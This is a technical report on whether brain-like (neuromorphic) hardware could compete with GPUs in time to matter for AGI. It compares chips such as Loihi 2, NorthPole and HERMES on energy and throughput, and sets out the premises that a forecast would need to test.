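# Will neuromorphic hardware mature too slowly to matter for AGI, and how could that be forecast?

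## What is neuromorphic hardware, and why might it come too late to matter?

Neuromorphic hardware is computing hardware modelled on the brain. The idea goes back to the late 1980s, when Carver Mead at Caltech designed analog chips that imitated the retina and the cochlea. Those chips kept memory and processing in one place, according to the review *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants*. Nearly forty years later, AI still runs almost entirely on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar digital chips, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which this report calls conventional accelerators.

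Rager and Webster (2023) argued in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* that people who study the risks of advanced AI may need to pay attention to brain-like hardware. They also raised an objection to their own argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, might well arrive on conventional accelerators while brain-like hardware is still in the laboratory, which would leave little reason to study it. The strength of this objection depends on what the hardware is supposed to be good for, and the case for it starts with a weakness of GPUs.

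### Why moving data costs energy

A neural network is mostly a very large table of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from data, and inference runs the finished model. In both, most of the work is multiplying weights by inputs and adding up the products. A GPU has many small circuits for doing this, but no room beside them for all the weights of a large model. The weights are stored in separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, so the GPU has to fetch a batch, use it, and clear space for the next. Computer architects call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

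On Nvidia's A100 GPU, fetching a weight from HBM takes about 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic then done with it. This estimate uses figures from *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a tool for predicting the energy use of language models, which draws on published measurements of the chip. One 16-bit operation in the chip's matrix units takes about 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and reading one byte from HBM takes about 105. A 16-bit weight fills two bytes, so fetching it takes about 210 picojoules. The GPU then performs one multiplication and one addition with it, which together take about 1.4 picojoules.

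Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and an ordinary dense model needs all its weights for every token. For a model with 8 billion weights serving a single user, fetching the weights takes roughly 1.7 joules per token, while the useful arithmetic takes about 0.01. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for an older generation of chips, with each access to external memory using 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an operation on the chip.

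This sum flatters the case for brain-like hardware, because companies that run large models rarely serve one user at a time. They fetch a weight once and apply it to many requests. With 64 users in a batch, the fetch costs each of them about 3.3 picojoules per weight, and at around 150 users the two costs are level. (Batching doesn't remove everything. Each user's conversation has its own stored working data, which the GPU also has to read, and which grows as the conversation does.)

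The waste also differs between training and inference. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that training handles many tokens at once, as does the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. Each fetched weight is then used in many calculations, and arithmetic is often the limit. When the model writes its answer, it generates tokens sequentially, and memory is the limit. Hardware that avoids moving weights therefore helps most with generating text. Such hardware should matter less if AGI depends on larger training runs than if it depends on cheap inference.

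### Three families of brain-like hardware

In a brain, a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. Engineers have tried to build something similar in quite different ways, and how soon the hardware could be useful depends heavily on the approach.

**Digital spiking chips** use ordinary transistors to run spiking neural networks, in which each unit keeps a running total of its inputs and sends a brief pulse, called a spike, when the total crosses a threshold. Units that receive no spikes have little to compute, so the chips save energy mainly when most units are quiet. The chips also place small blocks of memory among the units, so that each weight is stored close to the circuit that uses it. Examples include Intel's research chip Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2, which SpiNNcloud Systems sells.

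Digital neuromorphic designs are the closest to commercial use because they rely on conventional memory and on CMOS, the standard process for making chips, according to the review *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). Furber (2023) writes in *Digital neuromorphic technology* that digital designs can also use the most advanced manufacturing processes and behave the same way every time, but grants that analog circuits are inherently more energy-efficient.

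**Analog and mixed-signal in-memory chips** go after that edge. In-memory computing means doing the arithmetic inside the memory that stores the weights. The usual layout is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a small component at every crossing. The component's conductance (how easily it passes current) represents a weight. To multiply, the chip puts a voltage on each row, and the current through each crossing is then the voltage times the conductance, by Ohm's law. The currents add up as they flow into the shared column wire. For column *j*,

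*I<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *G<sub>ij</sub>* *V<sub>i</sub>*

where *V<sub>i</sub>* is the voltage on row *i* and *G<sub>ij</sub>* the conductance where row and column meet. Put 0.2 volts across 30 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 50, and the column carries 6 + 5 = 11 microamps. Nobody fetched a weight. In the ideal case every column settles at once, so the time for the whole calculation doesn't grow with the size of the grid.

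The component at the crossing is often a memristor, which can store a weight because its electrical resistance depends on the voltages or currents previously applied to it. *Self-Organising Memristive Networks as Physical Learning Systems* (Caravelli, Milano and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways of making one. In some, metal ions build or dissolve a conducting filament. In others, a material switches between a crystalline and a disordered state. IBM's HERMES chip uses the latter, called phase-change memory, in 64 cores. IBM Research presents its analog work as a way to avoid constantly moving data between memory and processor. In-memory chips need not use spikes, and IBM's target is ordinary deep neural networks.

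Physical conductances drift over time and vary between components that should be identical, which reduces the accuracy of a large grid. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*, a 2026 perspective on chips that combine sensing, memory and computation, places the fully analog versions largely at technology readiness levels 4 to 5 out of 9. Components at those levels work in a laboratory or a realistic test setting, but they are some way short of a product.

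Researchers make **self-assembled nanowire networks** by drying a drop of suspended tiny wires, commonly silver with a polymer coating, on an insulating surface. The wires settle in a random tangle, so no machine has to print the pattern and every device is different. Each place where two wires touch behaves like a memristor. Under a voltage, silver ions cross the gap and form a conducting filament. When the voltage is removed, the filament dissolves over milliseconds to seconds, so the junction has a short memory of what passed through it. *Intrinsic Neuro-Synaptic Spiking Dynamics and Resonance in Memristive Networks* (2026) reports that spiking behaviour arises in such networks from the physics of the material, without a circuit designed to produce it.

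Researchers mostly use a random tangle for reservoir computing. They feed a signal in at some electrodes, read the distorted result at others, and train only a simple output layer, usually in software, to interpret it. Caravelli and colleagues list experiments that applied this method to short audio clips, Braille characters, and images such as handwritten digits. The open questions they identify include how much energy real-world tasks need and how many states a network can store.

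More seriously, nobody can set the junctions one by one, so there is no obvious way to load a trained model into the network. Rager and Webster said the main bottleneck was controlling how the network changes, and they knew of no training algorithm that relied only on the network's own rewiring. As a workaround, they favoured physics-aware training, in which an external digital computer first finds the right control signals and the physical device then performs inference.

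Many kinds of neuromorphic hardware besides nanowires depend on an outside trainer. Loihi and SpiNNaker can learn on the chip, but developers train models for most neuromorphic processors on GPUs or other conventional machines and then transfer them, as Katti and colleagues note. Hardware that relies on this process is less an alternative route to AGI than a possibly cheaper way to run models trained elsewhere.

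### Hardware is not software

The word "neuromorphic" is used in different ways. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as a brain-inspired approach to both hardware and algorithms. The *Neuromorphic AI* page on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place, defines the term as AI with most of its functions copied from the brain and simulated on a computer. The same page lists Rager and Webster's piece on physical devices, which doesn't fit that definition.

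The question here concerns only physical devices. This matters for forecasting because a GPU can run a spiking neural network or any other brain-inspired program, so a breakthrough in such programs would not by itself be progress in neuromorphic hardware. It might even reduce demand for the hardware, because companies have less reason to buy new chips if a new algorithm runs well on the ones they already own.

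### The objection, and what it assumes

Rager and Webster first posted their argument in December 2022. They worried, among other things, that researchers would struggle to interpret AI running on neuromorphic hardware and that cheap manufacture could spread the hardware widely. The 2023 version lists four counterarguments, the first of which is that neuromorphic hardware "is developing too slowly to matter" because other developments will settle the course of AGI before the hardware becomes practical.

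They didn't try to refute this, but invited forecasting experts to assess how likely the hardware was to become competitive with conventional approaches on timelines relevant to AGI, and what impact that would have. To their knowledge, nobody had published such an assessment. When Rager and Webster's post appeared on LessWrong, one reader asked whether anyone knew how competitive these approaches were. Another thought AGI would become "vastly easier" if neuromorphic chips were in wide use, but gave no figures.

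Rager seems to mostly agree with the objection, at least for nanowires. The project page for *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* says advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional architectures, because standard designs have attracted heavy investment and the problems of manufacturing nanowire devices remain unsolved. It also describes neuromorphic devices as the likely first choice for specialised edge devices (machines such as sensors that compute on the spot instead of in a data centre) because they use little energy. The page gives no dates or probabilities for these judgments, so they are not yet the forecast that the paper called for.

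Spelled out, the objection needs four premises:

1. AGI will come by a certain time.
2. Neuromorphic hardware will not be competitive by then.
3. AGI does not need neuromorphic hardware.
4. Hardware that arrives after AGI cannot change what matters.

Premise 2 is testable only if "competitive" has a definite meaning. A reasonable standard is that the hardware runs a named AI workload at equal quality, and at lower total cost or with more output per megawatt than the best conventional accelerator on sale that year. The comparison has to be with that year's best because conventional accelerators improve every year.

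Premises 1 and 2 together compare two uncertain dates, so looking only at the central guesses can mislead. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that someone expects AGI around 2032, give or take four years, and competitive hardware around 2037, give or take five. If those margins are standard deviations of two independent normal distributions, the hardware still comes first about 22% of the time, so concluding that it will probably be too late is not enough to justify ignoring it.

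The evidence for premise 1 comes from AGI timelines, including surveys, forecasts and trends in what AI can do. Assessing premise 2 requires prices, production plans, tests of specific models on specific chips, and data on how long earlier hardware took to get from prototype to market. Experts disagree about premise 2. In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, Muir and Sheik (2025) think wide commercial adoption is now in prospect "after several false starts". Katti and colleagues think racks of neuromorphic inference chips are unlikely to stand beside Nvidia's GPUs in the near term.

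Kudithipudi and colleagues hope for an "AlexNet moment", named after the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. AlexNet ran on just two GPUs, so they argue that a small system could be enough to start a similar boom. This is a fair point about how surprises happen, but it is weak evidence that one is due, since a field can go indefinitely without such a breakthrough.

Premise 3 depends on whether conventional accelerators can take AI to AGI. Katti and colleagues warn that energy production cannot keep up with the demand for computing. If power shortages did stall conventional AI short of AGI, premise 3 would be in doubt and the date in premise 1 would change too, so the two premises have to be judged together. Premise 4 has to be judged by arguments about which decisions would still be open and which dangers would remain once AGI exists, because chip benchmarks can't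 settle that question.

Refuting any one premise defeats the objection, but it doesn't show that the hardware matters for AGI. Neuromorphic chips could beat every rival at detecting wake words in earphones and still have no effect on AGI. This is presumably why Rager and Webster asked about impact as well as likelihood.

Premise 2 is also not equally strong for all three families. A company with a good digital spiking chip can order it from the kind of factory that already makes GPUs. Katti and colleagues say these chips are held back by immature software, the difficulty of training spiking networks and a shortage of large workloads that suit spikes. A new algorithm could ease all three problems without a new production line. Analog in-memory chips are harder to produce, because manufacturers must work unfamiliar materials into a standard process and then make millions of imperfect components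 behave consistently.

The objection is strongest for nanowire networks, which Rager and Webster chose as their main example. But a drop of suspended wires needs no lithography and perhaps no cleanroom, so if somebody learned to control the junctions, production might spread much faster than it could for a chip that needs a new factory. The science would be the slow part, so a forecast for nanowires would have to estimate when researchers will solve the junction problem, which is very different from estimating when Intel or SpiNNcloud might ship a better digital chip.

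## How far is it from running today's leading AI models?

No neuromorphic chip can run a frontier-scale language model, meaning one as large as the best that companies now offer. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concluded this in August 2026, and estimated that the largest spiking language models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models in everyday use. People who work on spiking models don't seem to disagree. In *SpikeToken*, Diez and Ghawaly (2026) built one of the parts that such a model would need, but still called today's neuromorphic hardware "insufficient for practical-scale language modeling".

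That ratio is a bit misleading. The largest models with "spiking" in their names have run on GPUs, while the 8-billion-parameter model that IBM has run on its brain-like chips doesn't use spikes. So it helps to look at what has run on the hardware itself. The digital chips have run the most.

### Digital chips

*Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, Intel's web page on its research, lists no chip newer than Loihi 2. Each Loihi 2 can hold about a million neurons and 120 million synapses (stored weights). In 2024 Intel put 1,152 of the chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven, and delivered it to Sandia National Laboratories. Hala Point has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts.

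Hala Point's synapse count matters more than its neuron count for running a language model, because a model's size is the number of its weights. Outside estimates put the largest models at around a trillion weights. If every synapse held one weight, Hala Point could store about an eighth of such a model.

Its peak speed is modest too. Intel puts it at 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, while one Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, peaks at nearly 4 quadrillion. The largest neuromorphic machine Intel has built therefore roughly matches five H100s, using about three-quarters of their power. Intel's headline efficiency for the machine, 15 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), comes from a test network with nine in ten of its connections removed and random noise as input. The network did no useful task, so the figure is an upper limit.

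Katti and colleagues collected peak figures for single chips:

| Chip | Where the weights sit | Process | Peak throughput | Power | Peak efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | on-chip SRAM | 7 nm | 33.9 TOPS | 2.26 W | 15 TOPS/W |
| SpiNNaker2 | on-chip SRAM | 22 nm | 4.6 TOPS | 0.72 W | 6.4 TOPS/W |
| HERMES, fast mode | phase-change cells | 14 nm | 63.1 TOPS | 6.49 W | 9.76 TOPS/W |
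| HERMES, precise mode | phase-change cells | 14 nm | 16.1 TOPS | 6.49 W | 2.48 TOPS/W |
| Nvidia H100 | separate HBM stacks | 5 nm | 3,958 TOPS | 700 W | 5.65 TOPS/W |

On these numbers, it takes about 117 Loihi 2 chips or 860 SpiNNaker2 chips to match the peak throughput of one H100. The table may overstate Loihi 2's throughput, since Intel's total for Hala Point works out to about 17 TOPS per chip, half the table's figure. The small chips do well per watt, but matching one GPU means wiring hundreds of them together, and moving each value between chips takes extra time and energy.

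SpiNNaker2 is more flexible than most of its rivals. It is a grid of small Arm processors with extra circuits for neural-network arithmetic, so it can run many kinds of program. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports that a small fully connected network took 1 millisecond and 7.1 microjoules on SpiNNaker2, compared with 3.4 milliseconds and 372 microjoules on the first Loihi. Oliver Rhodes, who works on these systems at Manchester, where the first SpiNNaker was developed, says in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026) that his group saves energy by putting processors to sleep whenever no spikes are coming in.

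Like Hala Point, China's Darwin Monkey has at least a billion neurons. The two machines are good evidence that engineers can connect a great many spiking units, but weaker evidence that such hardware can run language models. Neuron counts are a poor guide to that ability.

IBM's NorthPole is the hardest chip to classify. Yousefzadeh lists it as the successor to TrueNorth, a spiking chip that IBM unveiled in 2014, and both chips keep memory close to the circuits that compute. But NorthPole runs ordinary neural networks and doesn't spike, so some people don't count it as neuromorphic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* classifies it under near-memory inference. It barely qualifies as neuromorphic under the definition used here, because of its layout. Excluding it would remove the digital family's best result on language. The same survey reports that NorthPole has up to five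 times the energy efficiency of an H100 on vision tasks, and that IBM has moved it toward production.

### Analog chips and nanowires

IBM's HERMES chip can read its crossbars in one phase or, for more precision, in four. As the table shows, the four-phase mode cuts both throughput and efficiency by about three-quarters, so at peak the chip is more efficient than an H100 only in the less precise mode. Some neural networks tolerate that imprecision well. Katti and colleagues list limited weight density and cell variability among the chip's main problems, so for now it is suited to small networks.

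A more eye-catching result came in July 2026 from Yang Yuchao's team at Peking University, which made a 40-nanometre phase-change chip for neural dynamical systems. These systems use a neural network inside an equation that describes how something changes over time. Solving the equation means repeatedly taking a small step, estimating the error, and adjusting the size of the next step. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) reported that the chip reconstructed the folded surfaces of the brain's white and grey matter in under half a second.

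The speedup over an Nvidia A100, a GPU two generations behind the B200, ranged from 50 to 478 times. According to the abstract of *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), the comparison combines hardware measurements and simulations. Against other hardware designed for the same kind of problem, the gain was 4 to 36 times in speed and 12 to 25 times in power. The drift of phase-change cells is normally a nuisance, but the team controlled it precisely enough to compute with it.

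None of this is close to running a language model. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the in-memory and drift arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres and run at 50 megahertz. Despite the broader claim in the title, the chip is a fast solver for one family of equations.

Nanowire networks are much further from running such models. To run a language model, a network would have to learn inside the wires, take in and output many values at once, and keep what it had learned. In reservoir computing, only the output layer learns, and the filaments in the junctions fade within seconds. In an invented but typical example, a device with 16 readout electrodes sorts handwritten digits into ten classes, so the trained layer has 160 weights, all of them outside the network. Even a small language model of 370 million parameters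 passes 1,024 numbers from each layer to the next. Spikes that arise from the physics of the wires don't provide any of the three missing abilities.

### Which language models have run, and on what

The best-documented language model on a spiking chip has only 370 million parameters. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted it for the chip in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Each of its weights is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scale, so multiplying by a weight reduces to adding, subtracting or skipping, which suits the chip. The model keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention, the mechanism most language models use to look back over all the earlier text.

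The team implemented one block of the model on one Loihi 2 chip and estimated the whole model's performance from preliminary runs on a 32-chip system. For a single user, they estimated 41.5 tokens a second and 405 millijoules per token. They compared this with a conventional 500-million-parameter model, Qwen2.5, running on Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for robots and similar devices. The Jetson's best results were 15.4 tokens a second and 785 millijoules per token. By these estimates, Loihi 2 is nearly three times as fast and uses about half the energy per token.

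However, the Loihi model scored lower than Qwen, averaging 39.6 across six benchmarks against Qwen's 51.1. It got 49.4% on a test with two options per question and 22.8% on another where most questions have four, about what random guessing would get. Abreu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to training, which is plausible because a conventional model of the same size, trained the same way, scored only 41.1.

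They also ran their model on an H100, where it used about 10 joules per token, about 24 times as much as on Loihi 2. The H100 was serving one user at a time, which is when a GPU is least efficient. The H100 was faster and used less energy when reading a long prompt. On a 16,000-token prompt, it processed about 85,000 tokens a second at 0.9 millijoules each, while Loihi 2 stayed at about 6,600 tokens a second and 3.7 millijoules each.

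NorthPole has run a much more useful model. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025) describes a rack of 18 servers with 16 NorthPole cards each, 288 in all. The rack runs three copies of IBM's Granite-3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, for 28 simultaneous users, and each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, or about 357 a second. A single H100 serving one user can generate at most roughly 840 tokens a second on a model of that size stored at 4 bits per weight, or 210 at 16 bits, because it has to read the weights from memory for each token. So NorthPole's speed per user is in the range of current GPUs, on a model that people use. But the cards are still research prototypes, and the largest models reportedly have about a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Granite-3.3.

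The biggest spiking models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its first SpikingBrain release included models of 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later 5-billion-parameter model, made by replacing the attention in the conventional model Qwen3-4B with kinds that need less computation, then continuing training on 14 billion tokens. This language-model conversion took about 4,700 hours of A100 time, which is very little for a model of this size.

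The converted model kept most of the original's ability, averaging 66.3 across eight benchmarks against 69.6 for the basic version of Qwen3-4B. It lost more on harder material. On a test of finding information in long documents, it scored 50.9 to Qwen's 62.3. After both models had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, it solved 33% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while Qwen solved 77%. A further round of training raised the converted model's score to 47%.

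The model's most striking speed gain, a first token ten times sooner on a prompt of 4 million tokens, was measured on GPUs and comes from its more efficient attention, not from spikes. For neuromorphic hardware, Pan and colleagues turned the model's 8-bit activations (the values passed between units) into sequences of spikes and found that 64% of the slots were empty. They then designed a circuit to take advantage of the empty slots. In simulation, it took 71% less area and 47% less power than an ordinary 8-bit design. Those are good figures, but nobody has manufactured the chip, and running the model would take more than a circuit for multiplying matrices.

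The 76-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the August survey's range. A trillion is 200 times 5 billion, which is within "two to three orders of magnitude", but only 13 times 76 billion. This older model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, and its developers built the training system around accelerators from the Chinese company MetaX. Spiking software has come much closer to the frontier in parameter count than spiking hardware has.

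### What stands in the way

To train a network, a computer calculates the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This calculation doesn't work for spiking units, because their output is 0 while a running total *V* is below the threshold *V*<sub>th</sub> and 1 once it gets there. A small change in *V* nearly always leaves the output the same, so the slope is zero and gives no direction in which to move a weight. At the threshold, the output jumps and the slope is infinite.

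The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The unit still sends real spikes, but when the computer works out the adjustments it pretends that the jump was a smooth curve. *NeuronSpark* (2026) uses the S-shaped sigmoid function σ, whose slope is

*ds/dV* ≈ α σ(*x*) [1 − σ(*x*)], where *x* = α(*V* − *V*<sub>th</sub>)

With α set to 4, as in *NeuronSpark*, the slope is 1 at the threshold and about 0.07 one unit away. Training therefore makes sizeable adjustments to neurons that nearly fired and almost none to those that were far from firing. This works, but the gradient is for a slightly different network from the one that is running, and the mismatch can build up over many layers and time steps.

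Spiking networks are also trained on GPUs, which handle spikes badly. Yousefzadeh calls this training extremely slow. GPUs work best when doing one large calculation in parallel, but a spiking unit's state depends on what it did a moment earlier. *NeuronSpark* describes a model pretrained on eight rented H100s until the rental ran out. Its training loss was then about 3.5, roughly equivalent to choosing each next token from 33 equally likely candidates. Eight GPUs are a tiny fraction of what a frontier lab uses, so it is hard to tell how much of the weakness of spiking models is due to the spikes and how much to limited computing power.

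The larger projects mostly avoid this problem. Pan and colleagues trained with simplified units and expanded their values into spikes only for inference. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) trains a spiking model to imitate a conventional model's attention patterns and intermediate values as well as its answers. These shortcuts save a lot of computing, but they require someone to train a conventional model first, so the neuromorphic model comes later.

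Spikes can also add overhead at inference. An 8-bit activation can take 256 values, so a unit that encodes the value as a number of spikes may need 255 time steps to send what a GPU handles as one number. *BiSpikCLM* attributes high inference overhead to this kind of approximation, and researchers are working on better encodings. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) presents one that halves the number of time steps and produces no spikes in most of them, but says that models with billions of parameters that use only sparse additions are still a challenge.

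The second obstacle is memory. The chief advantage of brain-like chips is that they keep a model's weights close to where they are used. On digital chips, this means storing the weights in SRAM, which is fast but takes up much more area per bit than the DRAM in a GPU's memory stacks, so each chip holds little. A 288-card NorthPole rack holds three copies of Granite, which works out to up to 96 cards per copy. At 16 bits per weight, Granite's 8 billion parameters would occupy 16 gigabytes, and a single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

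Loihi 2 has the same problem. The 370-million-parameter model ran on a 32-chip system and may not have filled it. If it did, each chip held about 12 million weights, a tenth of its nominal capacity of 120 million. At that density, a trillion weights would need about 86,000 chips, the number in 75 Hala Point systems. Designers could add external memory, but then the chips would again have to fetch weights from a distance.

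Attention makes this worse because the hardware has to keep working data for each conversation. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, this data takes up 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, more than the weights. NorthPole's rack keeps it small by limiting each conversation to 2,048 tokens, around 1,500 words. The model on Loihi uses the fixed-size summary instead, so its speed and energy use don't change as the text gets longer. But a fixed-size summary has to leave things out, and Pan and colleagues say that models relying on one often do worse at precise retrieval from long texts. Their own compromise between the two methods still lost 11 points on the long-document test. Rhodes made the broader point to Scallan that keeping memory close to the processor restricts which algorithms the hardware can run.

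Attention poses a different problem for analog chips. A crossbar suits weights that don't change, but some of the numbers that attention multiplies by are new with every token, so the crossbar would have to keep writing values into its cells while the model generates text.

Analog chips also make errors that digital ones don't. In the earlier example, a column with 0.2 volts across 30 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across 50 gave 11 microamps. If the first cell drifts from 30 to 27 microsiemens, the same inputs give 10.4 microamps, about 5% too low, even though the intended weight hasn't changed. Engineers can recalibrate the chip, average several cells, or train the network to tolerate noise, but each remedy uses up some of the energy or area that the analog method saved. Analog circuits also don't benefit from shrinking the way digital ones do. Yousefzadeh notes that analog components become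 more vulnerable to noise as they get smaller, and that engineers have to redesign them for every new manufacturing process.

Software is another obstacle. Putting the language model on Loihi 2 meant writing low-level code for individual neurons. The chip's integer arithmetic has no sigmoid or inverse square root, so Abreu and colleagues used a lookup table for the sigmoid and adapted an old approximation method for the inverse square root. Each Loihi neuron stores only its own state, so even summing the squares of a layer's values, which takes one line of code on a GPU, requires extra neurons to collect values from all the others.

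*SpikeToken* gives some idea of how many basic tools are missing. Language models for spiking hardware have generally relied on ordinary software to split text into tokens. Diez and Ghawaly's spiking tokenizer learned a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens from about a megabyte of text, and all but a handful matched those found by the standard method. In its most faithful mode, this took 90 minutes on one processor core, compared with 1.4 seconds for the standard method. The finished tokenizer also worked in simulators of Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2. A tokenizer is trained only once, so the 90 minutes isn't a serious problem in itself, but it suggests that spiking methods are still far from being a convenient substitute.

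Better software and training methods would help on existing chips, but the shortage of on-chip memory comes from limited silicon area, and fixing it probably requires new hardware.

### Where the chips already sell

Neuromorphic chips have customers today, mostly for small, always-on jobs. BrainChip sells Akida, a spiking design that runs on milliwatts, as a blueprint for other firms to build into their own chips. Frontgrade Gaisler has licensed it for space processors, and NASA has evaluated it for spaceflight. SynSense began with analog processors and now also offers digital ones. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, bought GrAI Matter Labs, another neuromorphic start-up. SpiNNcloud sells SpiNNaker2.

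Sensors suit these chips because most of what a sensor picks up is uneventful. Robotics does too, because a small robot can't carry a large battery. Researchers at the National University of Singapore have combined artificial skin and vision sensors with a brain-like system that can run on Intel's Loihi, to give robots a sense of touch. Katti and colleagues describe an insect-sized drone that steers using a Loihi chip, and a navigation system on SpiNNaker that finds routes through vegetation as ants do. These are research projects, so they are better evidence of where a market might form than of an existing one.

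Some companies that sell neuromorphic chips want them to run language models. BrainChip has raised money for a version of Akida meant to run models with about 1.2 billion parameters entirely on a device. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could already run models with up to about 4 billion parameters on their existing chips.

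## What would it have to beat to be competitive?

A phone maker has little reason to add a neuromorphic chip for a job that the phone's existing chip already does. Data-centre operators, likewise, will switch only if the new hardware does the same work for less money or gets more work out of a limited supply of power. A chip's peak efficiency in TOPS/W, the usual headline figure, is a poor guide to whether it will do either.

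### Why headline efficiency misleads

Two correct figures for the H100's energy efficiency differ by a factor of four because they count operations differently. Katti and colleagues report 15 TOPS/W for Loihi 2 and 5.65 for the H100, which seems to make Loihi 2 about 2.7 times as efficient. The research group Epoch AI gives the H100 only 1.4 in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI counted 16-bit operations, while the larger figure counts 8-bit ones, which doubles it. The larger figure also assumes sparsity, which doubles it again: Nvidia's GPUs can skip half the weights if two in every group of four are zero, and the skipped operations are counted as if the chip had done them.

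Loihi 2's figure has a similar problem, because Intel's test used a network with nine in ten of its connections removed. A model with few zero weights would get neither advantage.

A peak figure also assumes that data always reach the arithmetic circuits in time. The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* uses to compare chips, drops that assumption:

attainable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

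Here *P* is the peak number of operations per second, *B* is the number of bytes the memory delivers per second, and *I* is the number of operations the chip performs on each byte. Without skipping any operations, an H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. When a model writes text for one user, the chip does two operations (a multiplication and an addition) with each one-byte weight. Its speed therefore can't exceed 3.35 × 2 = 6.7 trillion operations a second, about a third of one percent of the peak. It would take nearly 300 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Even then, attention would run below peak speed, because each conversation has its own data to read.

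Neuromorphic chips fall short of their peaks too. Abreu and colleagues ran their 370-million-parameter language model on an H100 as well as estimating its performance on Loihi 2, so their results allow a direct check. At two operations per weight, each token takes about 0.74 billion operations. Dividing that by the energy per token gives the efficiency each chip delivers, here in billions of operations per joule (1 TOPS/W is 1,000 of these):

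| Chip | Headline peak | Writing text for one user | Reading a long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 (estimated) | 15,000 | 1.8 | 200 |
| H100 | 5,650 | 0.076 | 820 |

So with the same model, Loihi 2 is about 24 times as efficient as the H100 at one job and a quarter as efficient at the other. You couldn't predict either result from the headline ratio of 2.7.

The H100 did the first job for a single user. If it could serve about 25 users at once without drawing more power, Loihi 2 would lose its advantage. Katti and colleagues say neuromorphic systems lack the batching that data centres need. Batching slows each user down, so a fair test would set a minimum speed per user and compare how many users each machine can serve at that speed.

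The result also depends on which chip Loihi 2 is compared with. The H100 dates from 2022, and it wasn't the most efficient accelerator even in 2024, when Epoch AI credited Meta's MTIA chip with up to 2.1 TOPS/W in 16-bit arithmetic against the H100's 1.4. If peak efficiency has risen by 26 to 40% a year since 2022, roughly the range of published trends, a leading chip in 2026 would reach 14 to 22 TOPS/W on the measure that put the H100 at 5.65, which would eliminate all or nearly all of Loihi 2's lead.

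On the other hand, Loihi 2 is a 2021 design on an older manufacturing process. A comparison of the two approaches, rather than two products, should allow for how much a newer process would improve Loihi. A buyer has no reason to do so until somebody builds a Loihi chip on the newer process.

### When spikes save energy

A spiking chip saves energy by skipping units that have nothing to send. An ordinary network does one multiplication and one addition at each connection. A spiking network does one addition at each connection every time the unit behind it fires. Suppose units fire *f* times on average per answer, and handling one spike at one connection costs *r* times as much as a multiplication plus an addition. Then, roughly,

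energy of spiking network ÷ energy of ordinary network = *f* × *r*

and spikes save energy only if *f* is below 1/*r*. Additions are cheaper than multiplications, which suggests a small *r*. But reading the weight often costs more than the arithmetic, and a chip that reads it again for every spike gains little from simpler sums. If *r* is 0.5, the average unit can fire at most twice per answer before the advantage disappears. (This ignores the energy for storing and updating each unit's running total, some of which the chip spends even on quiet units.)

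Yousefzadeh notes that usually only 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons are active at any moment. A network in which 5% of units fire at each of ten time steps averages half a spike per unit, so it could well use less energy than a conventional network, but one that sends each 8-bit value as a count of spikes may need dozens per unit and almost certainly won't. In the simulated circuit for SpikingBrain2.0, 64% of the spike slots were empty but power fell by only 47%, so skipping work doesn't save a proportional amount of energy.

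Differences between chips can easily outweigh the effect of spikes. In the small-network test that Yousefzadeh reports, the first Loihi used 52 times as much energy as SpiNNaker2, although both chips are designed to skip idle units. The first version of SENECA, a research chip from the Belgian institute IMEC, fell in between, at 34 microjoules. Yousefzadeh also cites several studies in which the flexibility of ordinary CPUs or GPUs helped them outperform specialised deep-learning or neuromorphic processors.

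Spiking chips have one clear opportunity to compete with GPUs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* explains that GPUs handle regular patterns of zeros well and irregular ones poorly. If a useful model turned out to have very sparse activity in unpredictable places, an event-driven chip could exploit that sparsity and a GPU mostly couldn't.

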